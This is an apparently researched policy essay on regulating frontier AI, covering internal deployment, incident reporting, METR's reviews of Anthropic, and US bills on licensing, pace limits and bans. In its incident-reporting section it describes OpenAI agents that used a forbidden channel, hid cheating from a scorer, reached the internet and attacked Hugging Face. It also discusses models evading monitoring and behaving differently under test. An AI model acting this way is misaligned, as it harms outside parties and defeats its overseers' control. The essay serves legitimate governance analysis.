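Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. The evaluations would test for loss of control and "scheming", in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Congress has not passed the bill.

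The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a system without complying, and the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the duty to take part may cover a company that uses its system only for internal research, but that officials cannot use the ban to make it comply.

| Rules | Reports on internal use | What officials can see | If the developer falls short |
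|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Summaries, unless the attorney general investigates | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Summaries, plus anything that later rules add | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
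| EU Code of Practice, backed by the AI Act | General framework; detailed report only when the model goes on the market | Documents and the model itself, on request | Under the Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Senate bill, not law | None unless officials ask | Code, training data and weights, on request | Ban on release |

For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million.

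### The Hugging Face attack as a reportable incident

OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own models on 20 July 2026. If the attack counted as an incident under all three sets of rules, and if New York's law had been in force, a report would have been due in New York by 23 July, in Brussels by 25 July (the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach) and in California by 4 August. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have required an earlier warning.

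It is unclear whether the attack counted as a critical safety incident under either state law. Both laws limit the term to four kinds of incident. Three require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents used a forbidden message channel and aimed to hide their cheating from the scorer, in a test meant to measure hacking rather than deception. This comes close to the fourth kind, but OpenAI could dispute that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

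The AI Act has a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the attack on Hugging Face may not have been a "serious incident" as the Act defines it. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, and harm to property seems to mean damage to physical objects. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but a voluntary code is a less secure basis for a fine than a definition in the Act.

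The most useful reports would have covered the weeks before the attack, when OpenAI's staff saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. Nobody had been hurt and nothing outside the company had been damaged, so those events fit the legal definitions even less. A drafter who wants early warnings should require a report whenever a model leaves its test environment, gains access it was not given or evades monitoring, whether or not harm follows. This rule would produce many trivial reports, so it would need a short form and a longer deadline for minor cases.

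### Unclear scope

Kwon and Casper compared the four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps, which they trace to assumptions inherited from product regulation. One is that the rules often don't make clear whether they cover internal deployment. In the EU, this is the subject of the dispute over Recital 97. In California and New York, a framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results.

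The problem is a little narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest, because the duty to send summaries covers any internal use, however limited. But neither state defines "internal use", and a developer could argue that a test such as the one in July doesn't count as use.

One proposal would make duties depend on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which are trained to comply with any request and which companies would not offer to customers. These rules would fit the danger well, but officials would have to rely on the company's own account of the facts. Alternatively, duties could begin once staff had used a model for more than a set amount of computation. This is easier to check, but a million harmless meeting summaries might trigger the rule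 sooner than one risky experiment.

### One-off checks on changing models

A company that sells a model has reasons to keep each version stable because customers build products on it. But inside the company, engineers can retrain a model every day, connect it to new tools or make several variants of it. A risk assessment done in January may therefore describe a model that no longer exists in March.

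The EU's Code requires a new assessment after certain changes, such as more computation or access to more tools, and an updated report when the change is material. The two American states require regular summaries and let the developer set its own criteria. In all three jurisdictions, the developer largely decides which changes matter.

Suppose a company treats any change to a model as immaterial if it raises the model's success rate in a hacking test by less than two percentage points. Thirty changes of one point each could take the rate from 20 to 50 per cent without triggering a new assessment. A law can prevent this by requiring the developer to compare the current model with the last version it fully assessed, rather than with the version immediately before it. It can also require a record of every modification so that an inspector can check the comparison.

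### What regulators cannot know

A model used only by a developer's staff doesn't get the attention that a model on the market gets from customers, researchers, journalists and competitors, so regulators depend on the developer, a whistleblower or an accident to learn that it exists. Kwon and Casper point out that the Senate bill is circular because officials could demand almost anything from a covered developer, but would first need the same kind of information to know whom to ask.

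New York's register partly solves this because large developers have to identify themselves, but it doesn't show which models they have. Requiring each company to report every model it has in training, storage or use would fill that gap, especially if each entry included a sentence on the model's purpose.

Even then, someone has to verify what developers report. Both state laws require summaries of assessments but not the underlying test results. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

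### What to ask about models in internal use

A regulator that has found out about an internal model still has to know what to ask. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Several have answers that officials could compare between companies:

- How much of the computation that the company uses to run models internally goes to these models?
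- Do the models work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review?
- Has the company tried to make a model fool its monitoring systems?
- Which uses does it prohibit, and who has access?

Charnock and colleagues include models that are also on sale if the developer uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or maintaining its own infrastructure. A drafter should probably do the same. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public when it took part in the July attack, so a rule limited to models that are never released outside the company would not have covered it.

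From the answers to the questions about computation and human review, officials would also learn how far a company has automated its own research. SB 53 does not require companies to report this. A system that doubles the speed of research without helping to make weapons, committing crimes or evading control poses no catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. Under the EU's Code, developers are asked how they have used a model to build or evaluate other models, but in the report due when the model goes on the market.

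Disclosure can also create risks. Competitors might learn about a new training run or a useful method. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, others might hurry to do the same. Attackers could use a detailed description of safeguards to get around them, and so could a misaligned model that came across it.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. A company could also delay information about a new model or report computation as a rough share. They concede that nothing fully protects a company from the embarrassment of admitting to a bad practice, though that embarrassment is arguably one purpose of disclosure. They also report that David Rein of the research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal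 monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which an outsider could not have done from a public summary.

### Official requests and filings so far

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. It can fine providers for giving incomplete or misleading answers as well as for breaking the rules. When the Commission does not know which company to ask, it can send the same questions to every likely one, as it did with more than 30 companies at the end of August. But it sent those questions only after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents. The powers also apply only to providers that the Act covers, so a laboratory with no model on the EU market could decline to answer.

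It is much harder to tell how SB 53 is working. Early in 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not opened its official reporting system and was directing companies to a contact address, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The companies' summaries of internal risk are secret. Starting in 2027, the state will publish annual reports on incidents, with the companies' names removed. No enforcement action under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026.

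California's suit against OpenAI rests mainly on older laws. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its maximum penalty is $1 million, compared with the $2,500 per violation that the state seeks from each defendant. However, it exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time, and a prosecutor would have to connect a false or misleading statement to a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

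### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best evidence on the quality of developers' reports comes from METR, which Anthropic has given access to non-public material. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to outside assessors, but does not require the company to give any of them access.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. When METR published the review in May, it also published an updated version that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Outside criticism had apparently improved the company's report, but that did not necessarily make its models safer.

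Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was 186 pages long and covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because METR trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

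METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and because of them it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could therefore have correctly concluded that the overall risk was low but misunderstood why. The reason matters because a safeguard might still work on a more capable model, whereas a limit on capability disappears as models improve.

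METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a different approach, examining the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR judged that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising for misalignment than examining one model when it goes on sale. This supports the regular reporting in the state laws more than the EU's requirement for a detailed report when a model is put on the market. But all four companies took part voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide could have refused.

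### Paperwork, secrets and self-written standards

The paperwork is a modest burden for the companies concerned. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and Charnock and colleagues note that these developers routinely run many of the tests a regulator would want. The burden grows if each state requires a different form. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. Legislatures could extend that arrangement to the other reports.

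Secrecy is harder to deal with. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but not from a regulator. SB 53 allows redactions in published documents and requires the company to keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't expressly give the Office of Emergency Services the right to read it. A drafter could add that right in one sentence, but the office would also need staff who could understand the text and computers secure enough to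 store it.

The most serious objection is that developers write the standards they then have to meet. They have a reason to promise little, because a demanding promise exposes them to a penalty if they break it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, complained that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Companies do need to be able to replace a test that no longer works, but a law could let them choose the method and still set a minimum, such as testing whether the barriers around a model hold before each hacking exercise.

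Similarly, a bill in New York would have the Department of Financial Services set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk, according to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026). The bill went to committee in May.

### Whether disclosure has to come first

Supporters of disclosure argue that governments know too little to write stricter rules yet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the dilemma that SB 53 was meant to ease, in which acting too early may lock a bad policy into law and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. In the meantime, developers' reports give legislators evidence for the next law. AEI, a free-market think tank, also considers mandatory transparency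 the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The argument is strongest for automated AI research. There is no common measure of its effects, so a limit set today would be largely a guess. Standard reports would help show whether a limit is needed and what it should apply to.

The case for requiring disclosure first is weaker for hazards that are already well understood. After the summer's break-ins, legislatures don't need another year of quarterly summaries to learn that companies should seal test environments and monitor what happens inside them. The evidence that disclosure produces also depends on how the law defines disclosure. If the summaries are confidential, each company writes them to its own standard and nobody checks them, a legislature could still not know after years whether to go further. The Carnegie report itself calls for stronger evaluation,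 fuller information on serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates its own development.

Legislators also find it easy to stop after passing a disclosure law. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported in February that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, expected third-party audits to return only under California's next governor. The state moved sooner, publishing recommendations on 18 November for safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). A statute could make the next step less dependent on events by giving an agency a deadline to either set minimum standards or explain to the legislature why the reports show that none are needed.

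## Deciding whether to require permission, set limits or ban

A developer that files every report California law requires can keep training and using its model, whatever the reports reveal. To stop the developer, a legislature could require permission before a particular step, limit how quickly developers make their models more capable, or ban some models altogether. Members of the US Congress proposed all three in the second half of 2026, but none of their bills had become law by 5 December.

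### Approval before release is still a product rule

A law could forbid developers to release a frontier model until a government agency approves it. This would be far stricter than requiring them to publish a risk assessment, but it would still apply only at release. A developer could train the model, test it and let its staff use it for years without approval. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, so it would never have applied for approval. Even if the agency refused to approve a model, the company could still use it to build the next one.

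| Stage | What the government could do | Bill that would do this | What developers could still do without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | License the training run or forbid it | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Train models that the bill does not cover |
| During development | Limit the growth of capabilities or computing power; require human oversight | SAFE AI Act | Any research within the limits |
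| Before staff use the model | Test it | SAFE AI Act | Train it |
| Before release | Approve or refuse it | MONITOR Act, and SAFE through a power to block | Under MONITOR, train the model, test it and use it internally |
| In an emergency | Order the developer to stop | FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act | Everything, until the danger is serious and immediate |

Emergency powers can have the same gap as approval before release. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured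 testing. The attack began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might well not have applied to it.

### Four bills before Congress

Except in an emergency, the FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the four. It would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier draft, from June, would have required large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office.

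The emergency power is stronger. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that under the July version the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with a high opinion of the original bill, also says the power covers both development and deployment. The FRONTIER Act therefore partly regulates development, but the Secretary would have to learn of the danger in time. In July OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

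On 19 November, Trahan, a Democrat, outlined a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original with her, has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reports. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would create a full licensing regime in which nobody could release an advanced model without approval. Independent organisations would do the testing. This is probably the strictest of the four product rules, but a developer would not need approval for a model it did not release.

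The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff began to use them and again before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Act's sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Sara Jacobs's office, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Anyone judging the final text should check whether the Commerce Secretary's ordinary power to block a model also covers internal use. If it covers only release, a company might still be free to use a model internally after it failed the first test.

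The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, set limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, though the emergency orders would be available almost at once.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban both kinds and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place.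 Companies would then need authorisation to develop qualifying models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sanders plans to reintroduce the ban in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump still prefers voluntary measures. He would have to sign any bill unless two-thirds of each chamber overrode him.

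### Licensing a training run

The idea of licensing developers came partly from the industry. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended to a Senate committee creating an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability. OpenAI openly advocated such licences, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed weaker rules on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

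A licence for training could work like this:

1. A developer that plans a run above a compute threshold applies before it starts. It describes the planned computation, the security of its computers and the test results of its previous model.
2. The regulator approves the run up to a stated amount of computation.
3. The developer pauses at agreed points to test the unfinished model, and continues only if the results are within agreed limits.
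4. Staff use and public release each need a further approval.

The regulator has no model to test yet, so it has to base the first approval on evidence about the company, its safeguards and its earlier models. Some of this evidence is fairly reliable. For example, an inspector can check whether a test environment can reach the internet without having to predict what the next model will be able to do.

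The timing of the pauses also matters. Suppose a run of 10²⁷ floating-point operations takes 100 days at a steady rate, and the licence requires a test each time the total doubles, beginning at 1.25 × 10²⁶. The tests would fall on about days 13, 25 and 50, with none between day 50 and the end of the run. Evenly spaced tests would avoid this gap, but every pause leaves expensive chips idle unless the developer can move them to other work. The licence would also have to cover training after the main run, which can add dangerous abilities with much less computation.

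### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE draft is the first of these bills to address the pace of research directly. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how quickly their models gain capabilities or on the inputs they use to develop them.

Limits on inputs are easier to write, and the most obvious input to limit is training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, and better methods make it nearly three times as effective, for a combined gain of roughly twelvefold a year. If a regulator allowed training compute only to double each year, the combined gain would fall to about sixfold. A thousandfold gain would then take 3.9 years instead of 2.8.

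That delay is real, but it might not last. If automated AI research doubled the yearly gain from better methods, from threefold to sixfold, the total yearly gain would return to twelvefold even with the limit in force. A regulator that wanted to hold the pace down would have to keep tightening the limit, or also restrict the computation companies use for experiments and research agents.

A limit on capabilities would count gains from any source. It requires a test hard enough that models score well below the maximum, because a model that already succeeds at 95 per cent of the tasks can improve enormously without its score changing much. The developer would also learn only after training the model that it had exceeded the limit. The law would have to specify what the developer must then do with the model, such as store it securely without using it, or delete it.

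Amodei's proposal includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build more advanced successors. A fixed wait would have the most effect if research accelerated sharply, which is when regulators would have the least time to react. Suppose each model depends on help from the one before it, and a company needs 180 days to produce the next. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by half, to 270 days. If automation cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait quadruples the cycle, to 120 days. However fast the research becomes, the company cannot complete more than about four such cycles a year. But a company could avoid the wait by continually updating a single model and arguing that no new one had appeared, so the law would need to specify how much change makes a model new.

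The SAFE draft would also let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The requirement's effect would depend largely on how CAISI specified the levels. An engineer who has to approve 500 changes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. CAISI could require more than a signature by setting a minimum time per change or requiring the reviewer to be able to explain each one.

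Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. A narrow bill would avoid arguments about superintelligence, but legislators would still have to decide how much automation is too much.

### How other fields require permission

In his Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders compared AI companies to a toy maker whose product injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Both examples concern harm to customers. His bill is closer to the rules for drug trials, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens, under which governments require permission before anything is on sale.

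An American company that wants to try a new drug on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and then wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. The application contains results from animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug and a plan for the trial. An ethics board must also approve the plan. Trials usually begin with a few dozen people and grow to hundreds or thousands. The FDA decides separately whether the company may sell the drug for a particular disease.

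Before 1962, drug companies needed the FDA's clearance to sell a drug in the United States but not to run trials of it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by refusing to clear it. Meanwhile, the company that hoped to sell it sent more than two million tablets to over a thousand doctors for what it called investigational use. About 20,000 Americans received the tablets, and some of the pregnant women among them had babies with severe deformities. Congress tightened the rules on trials in 1962. Requiring approval before release would leave AI developers in much the same position as drug companies before that change, because they could still run trials without approval.

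The comparison with drugs fails in other ways. A drug has no effect until somebody takes it, so requiring permission for human trials covers most of the danger, but an AI agent can reach other people's computers while its developer is still testing it. A drug trial also measures a defined outcome in patients with a particular disease, and the drug sold is the same as the one tested. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of that disease to be tested against, and its developer may change the model soon after testing it.

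The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a nuclear power plant's site and design and issue a licence before anyone may build the reactor. Applicants submit a long safety analysis of possible accidents, from a broken pipe to an earthquake. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail and can combine those rates to estimate the likelihood of an accident. The commission's benchmark is that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

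Nobody can make such a calculation for an untrained model, because nobody has a list of its parts and their failure rates. AI development also moves faster than nuclear licensing. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for its licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would become about 250 times larger during a review of that length. Nuclear inspection is easier to copy than nuclear licensing. The commission stations its own staff at each plant, much as the SAFE draft plans to place evaluators inside companies. It normally moves them after seven years so that they do not get too close to the people they inspect.

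Pathogen research is the most useful comparison for internal deployment, because it is regulated even when a laboratory sells nothing. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government before possessing certain dangerous organisms, such as the Ebola virus. The government vets the people who will have access, and inspectors check the containment. Some experiments need further approval, including those that would make an organism resistant to the drugs doctors use against it. Officials mainly consider how strong the containment is, who is involved and why the work is being done, and they do not have to predict how an outbreak would unfold. An AI regulator could ask similar questions before a company's staff gave a new model access to internal systems.

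The biological rules have a weak point, which is that they depend heavily on a list of known organisms. Even work on known organisms can surprise researchers. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that a mousepox virus they had altered in the hope of making mice infertile killed mice that were naturally resistant to the disease or had been vaccinated against it. Such surprises are routine in AI, where the danger comes more from new abilities than from anything on a fixed list. AI companies also have far more money at stake than most virology laboratories, many of which depend on public grants that a government can withdraw.

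### A licence is only as good as its evidence

Requiring an official's approval does not make the underlying tests more reliable. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and testers can miss abilities that attackers later find. Suppose a regulator's tests detect a dangerous ability in 90 per cent of the models that have it, and ten models with that ability are submitted for approval. If the errors are independent, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

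The regulator also needs enough people to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed requirement for assessment before release and concludes that it would bind companies only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. CAISI would need the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it fell behind, companies would face either long queues or quick approvals that meant little.

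Much then depends on whether the regulator must prove danger or the company must prove safety. In its October review of Anthropic, METR found the risk probably low but the company's evidence inadequate. If the law had allowed a regulator to refuse a licence only on proof of danger, Anthropic would presumably have received one, but if Anthropic had been required to prove safety, the regulator would have had to refuse on the same evidence. A legislature should settle the burden of proof in the statute, because it may matter more than the choice of tests.

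Approval can make the public less safe if it protects a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred an injured patient from suing under state law over the device's safety. A year later the Court let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug, so whether approval blocks a lawsuit depends on how Congress writes each law. The Institute for Security and Technology holds that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, gives the other duties consequences. An AI licensing law should state that approval does not excuse a developer from liability for harm its model causes.

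### Regulators, auditors and political power

A licensing agency has to work closely with the few companies it licenses, and may come to share their view of what is reasonable. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned of this and of "regulatory moats" that keep out competitors in a September paper, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own.

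Anthropic's draft bill shows how much the details can favour the regulated company. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could stop a model's release or use only by persuading a judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now, and considers it a victory for the company's business interests. Six weeks later Amodei proposed much stronger rules, including tests that could block a model and outside evaluators with "employee-like access".

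The risk of capture is a reason to design the regulator carefully, and a large part of that is choosing who does the testing. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, private organisations would do the assessments, so a drafter has to decide who hires and pays them. An assessor that a developer can replace has a reason to be lenient. The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is a warning from aviation. The American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

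Giving the work to the government increases the risk that a few officials and companies gain too much power. An official who can withhold permission from a handful of companies has power over a technology that much of the economy uses, and might demand favours unrelated to safety. Licensed companies would also be protected from competitors, who could not build similar models without permission. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a charter system partly to limit corporate power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Smaller companies would apply to a new authority. But if politicians voted on each large company, permission to compete could depend on lobbying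 and political favour.

Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit both kinds of abuse. Anthropic's draft goes furthest by leaving the decision to a court, but its main weakness is the standard the judge would apply. AI agents can do a lot of damage during a hearing, so it might be better to let the Secretary issue a short emergency order that expires unless a judge confirms it. Such an order would work for a dangerous test, but not for automated research, where there may never be an imminent injury to show.

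### Definitions that cover today's models

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw current frontier models if its sponsors' description of them is accurate. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's list of six "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, inside a company or outside it. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models could already automate research and get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait.

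The sponsors want a pause and might not mind this, but a criminal ban on models that people already use is a much bigger step than a temporary pause on new development. Reason adds that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The word "possess" could also cover anyone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model, including a researcher studying how to make it safer.

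The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. It refers to matching human performance "across a broad range" of tasks, but doesn't specify which humans or how many tasks. Frontier models already outperform most people in mathematics, programming and many university subjects, but still fail at some things a child can do, so a prosecutor and a developer could each find plenty of tests to support their case. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across a broad enough range had become unacceptable.

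An overbroad rule in biology did no lasting damage because officials could make exceptions to it. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, and over the next three years the National Institutes of Health exempted ten of them. The exceptions worked because the sanction was a loss of funding, which officials could restore. Exceptions work less well when the penalty is prison, because few people will start work that might turn out to be a crime.

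Drafters who want to ban only future systems can name particular abilities, set a measurable threshold above what current models can do, and let an agency update the tests. If they want to ban today's most capable models, they should say so openly and specify how the law applies to people who already have copies.

### What a delay costs

Opponents of a ban also fear losing the benefits advanced AI might bring. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) argues that Sanders would give up possible advances in medicine, education and prosperity because of forecasts nobody can verify. Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, rejects a full pause partly because of these benefits and partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

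Drug regulation suggests that requiring permission can do a lot of harm that is hard to see. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter law of 1962 had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. But regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because everyone can see the victims of a bad drug, while patients who would have benefited from a drug that never reached them don't know it.

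The two sides disagree about how much a pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a six-month pause would cost $500 billion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion. The pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than one percentage point. AP reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. Someone who believes that may find a one-point reduction plausible, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will not. But a delay reduces the risk only if developers or governments use it to improve safeguards and development does not simply move abroad.

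Short delays are easier to justify than open-ended ones. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which suggests that a company can tolerate a delay of that length. A pause that ends only when a new federal department is ready is much harder to justify, because Congress might never provide the money or staff. If the pause ended automatically unless Congress voted to extend it, supporters would have to show that the time was being used well.

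### Research and free speech

Training a model is partly inquiry, and people often publish the result. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear whether this protection covers a model's trained parameters, which nobody can read as an argument. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censorship board must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and be subject to prompt review by a judge.

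A licence for very large training runs is easier to defend than a licence to publish. It regulates how an industrial facility operates, whatever ideas the resulting model expresses, and it does not apply to small experiments. Restrictions on releasing open-weight models are easier to challenge, and a ban on sharing research methods would be easier still. The SAFE draft's possible limits on computing power raise fewer problems of this kind than the ban bill's prohibition on possessing or funding a system with a listed trait.

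Lawmakers should take some care to protect academic freedom even where the Constitution permits a rule. Safety researchers sometimes have to build or keep a model with a dangerous ability so that they can learn how to detect that ability. Pathogen laboratories do comparable work under registration, and an AI law could similarly let registered researchers work with these models in sealed facilities, with quick approval for small projects.

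## Checking compliance through chips and data centres

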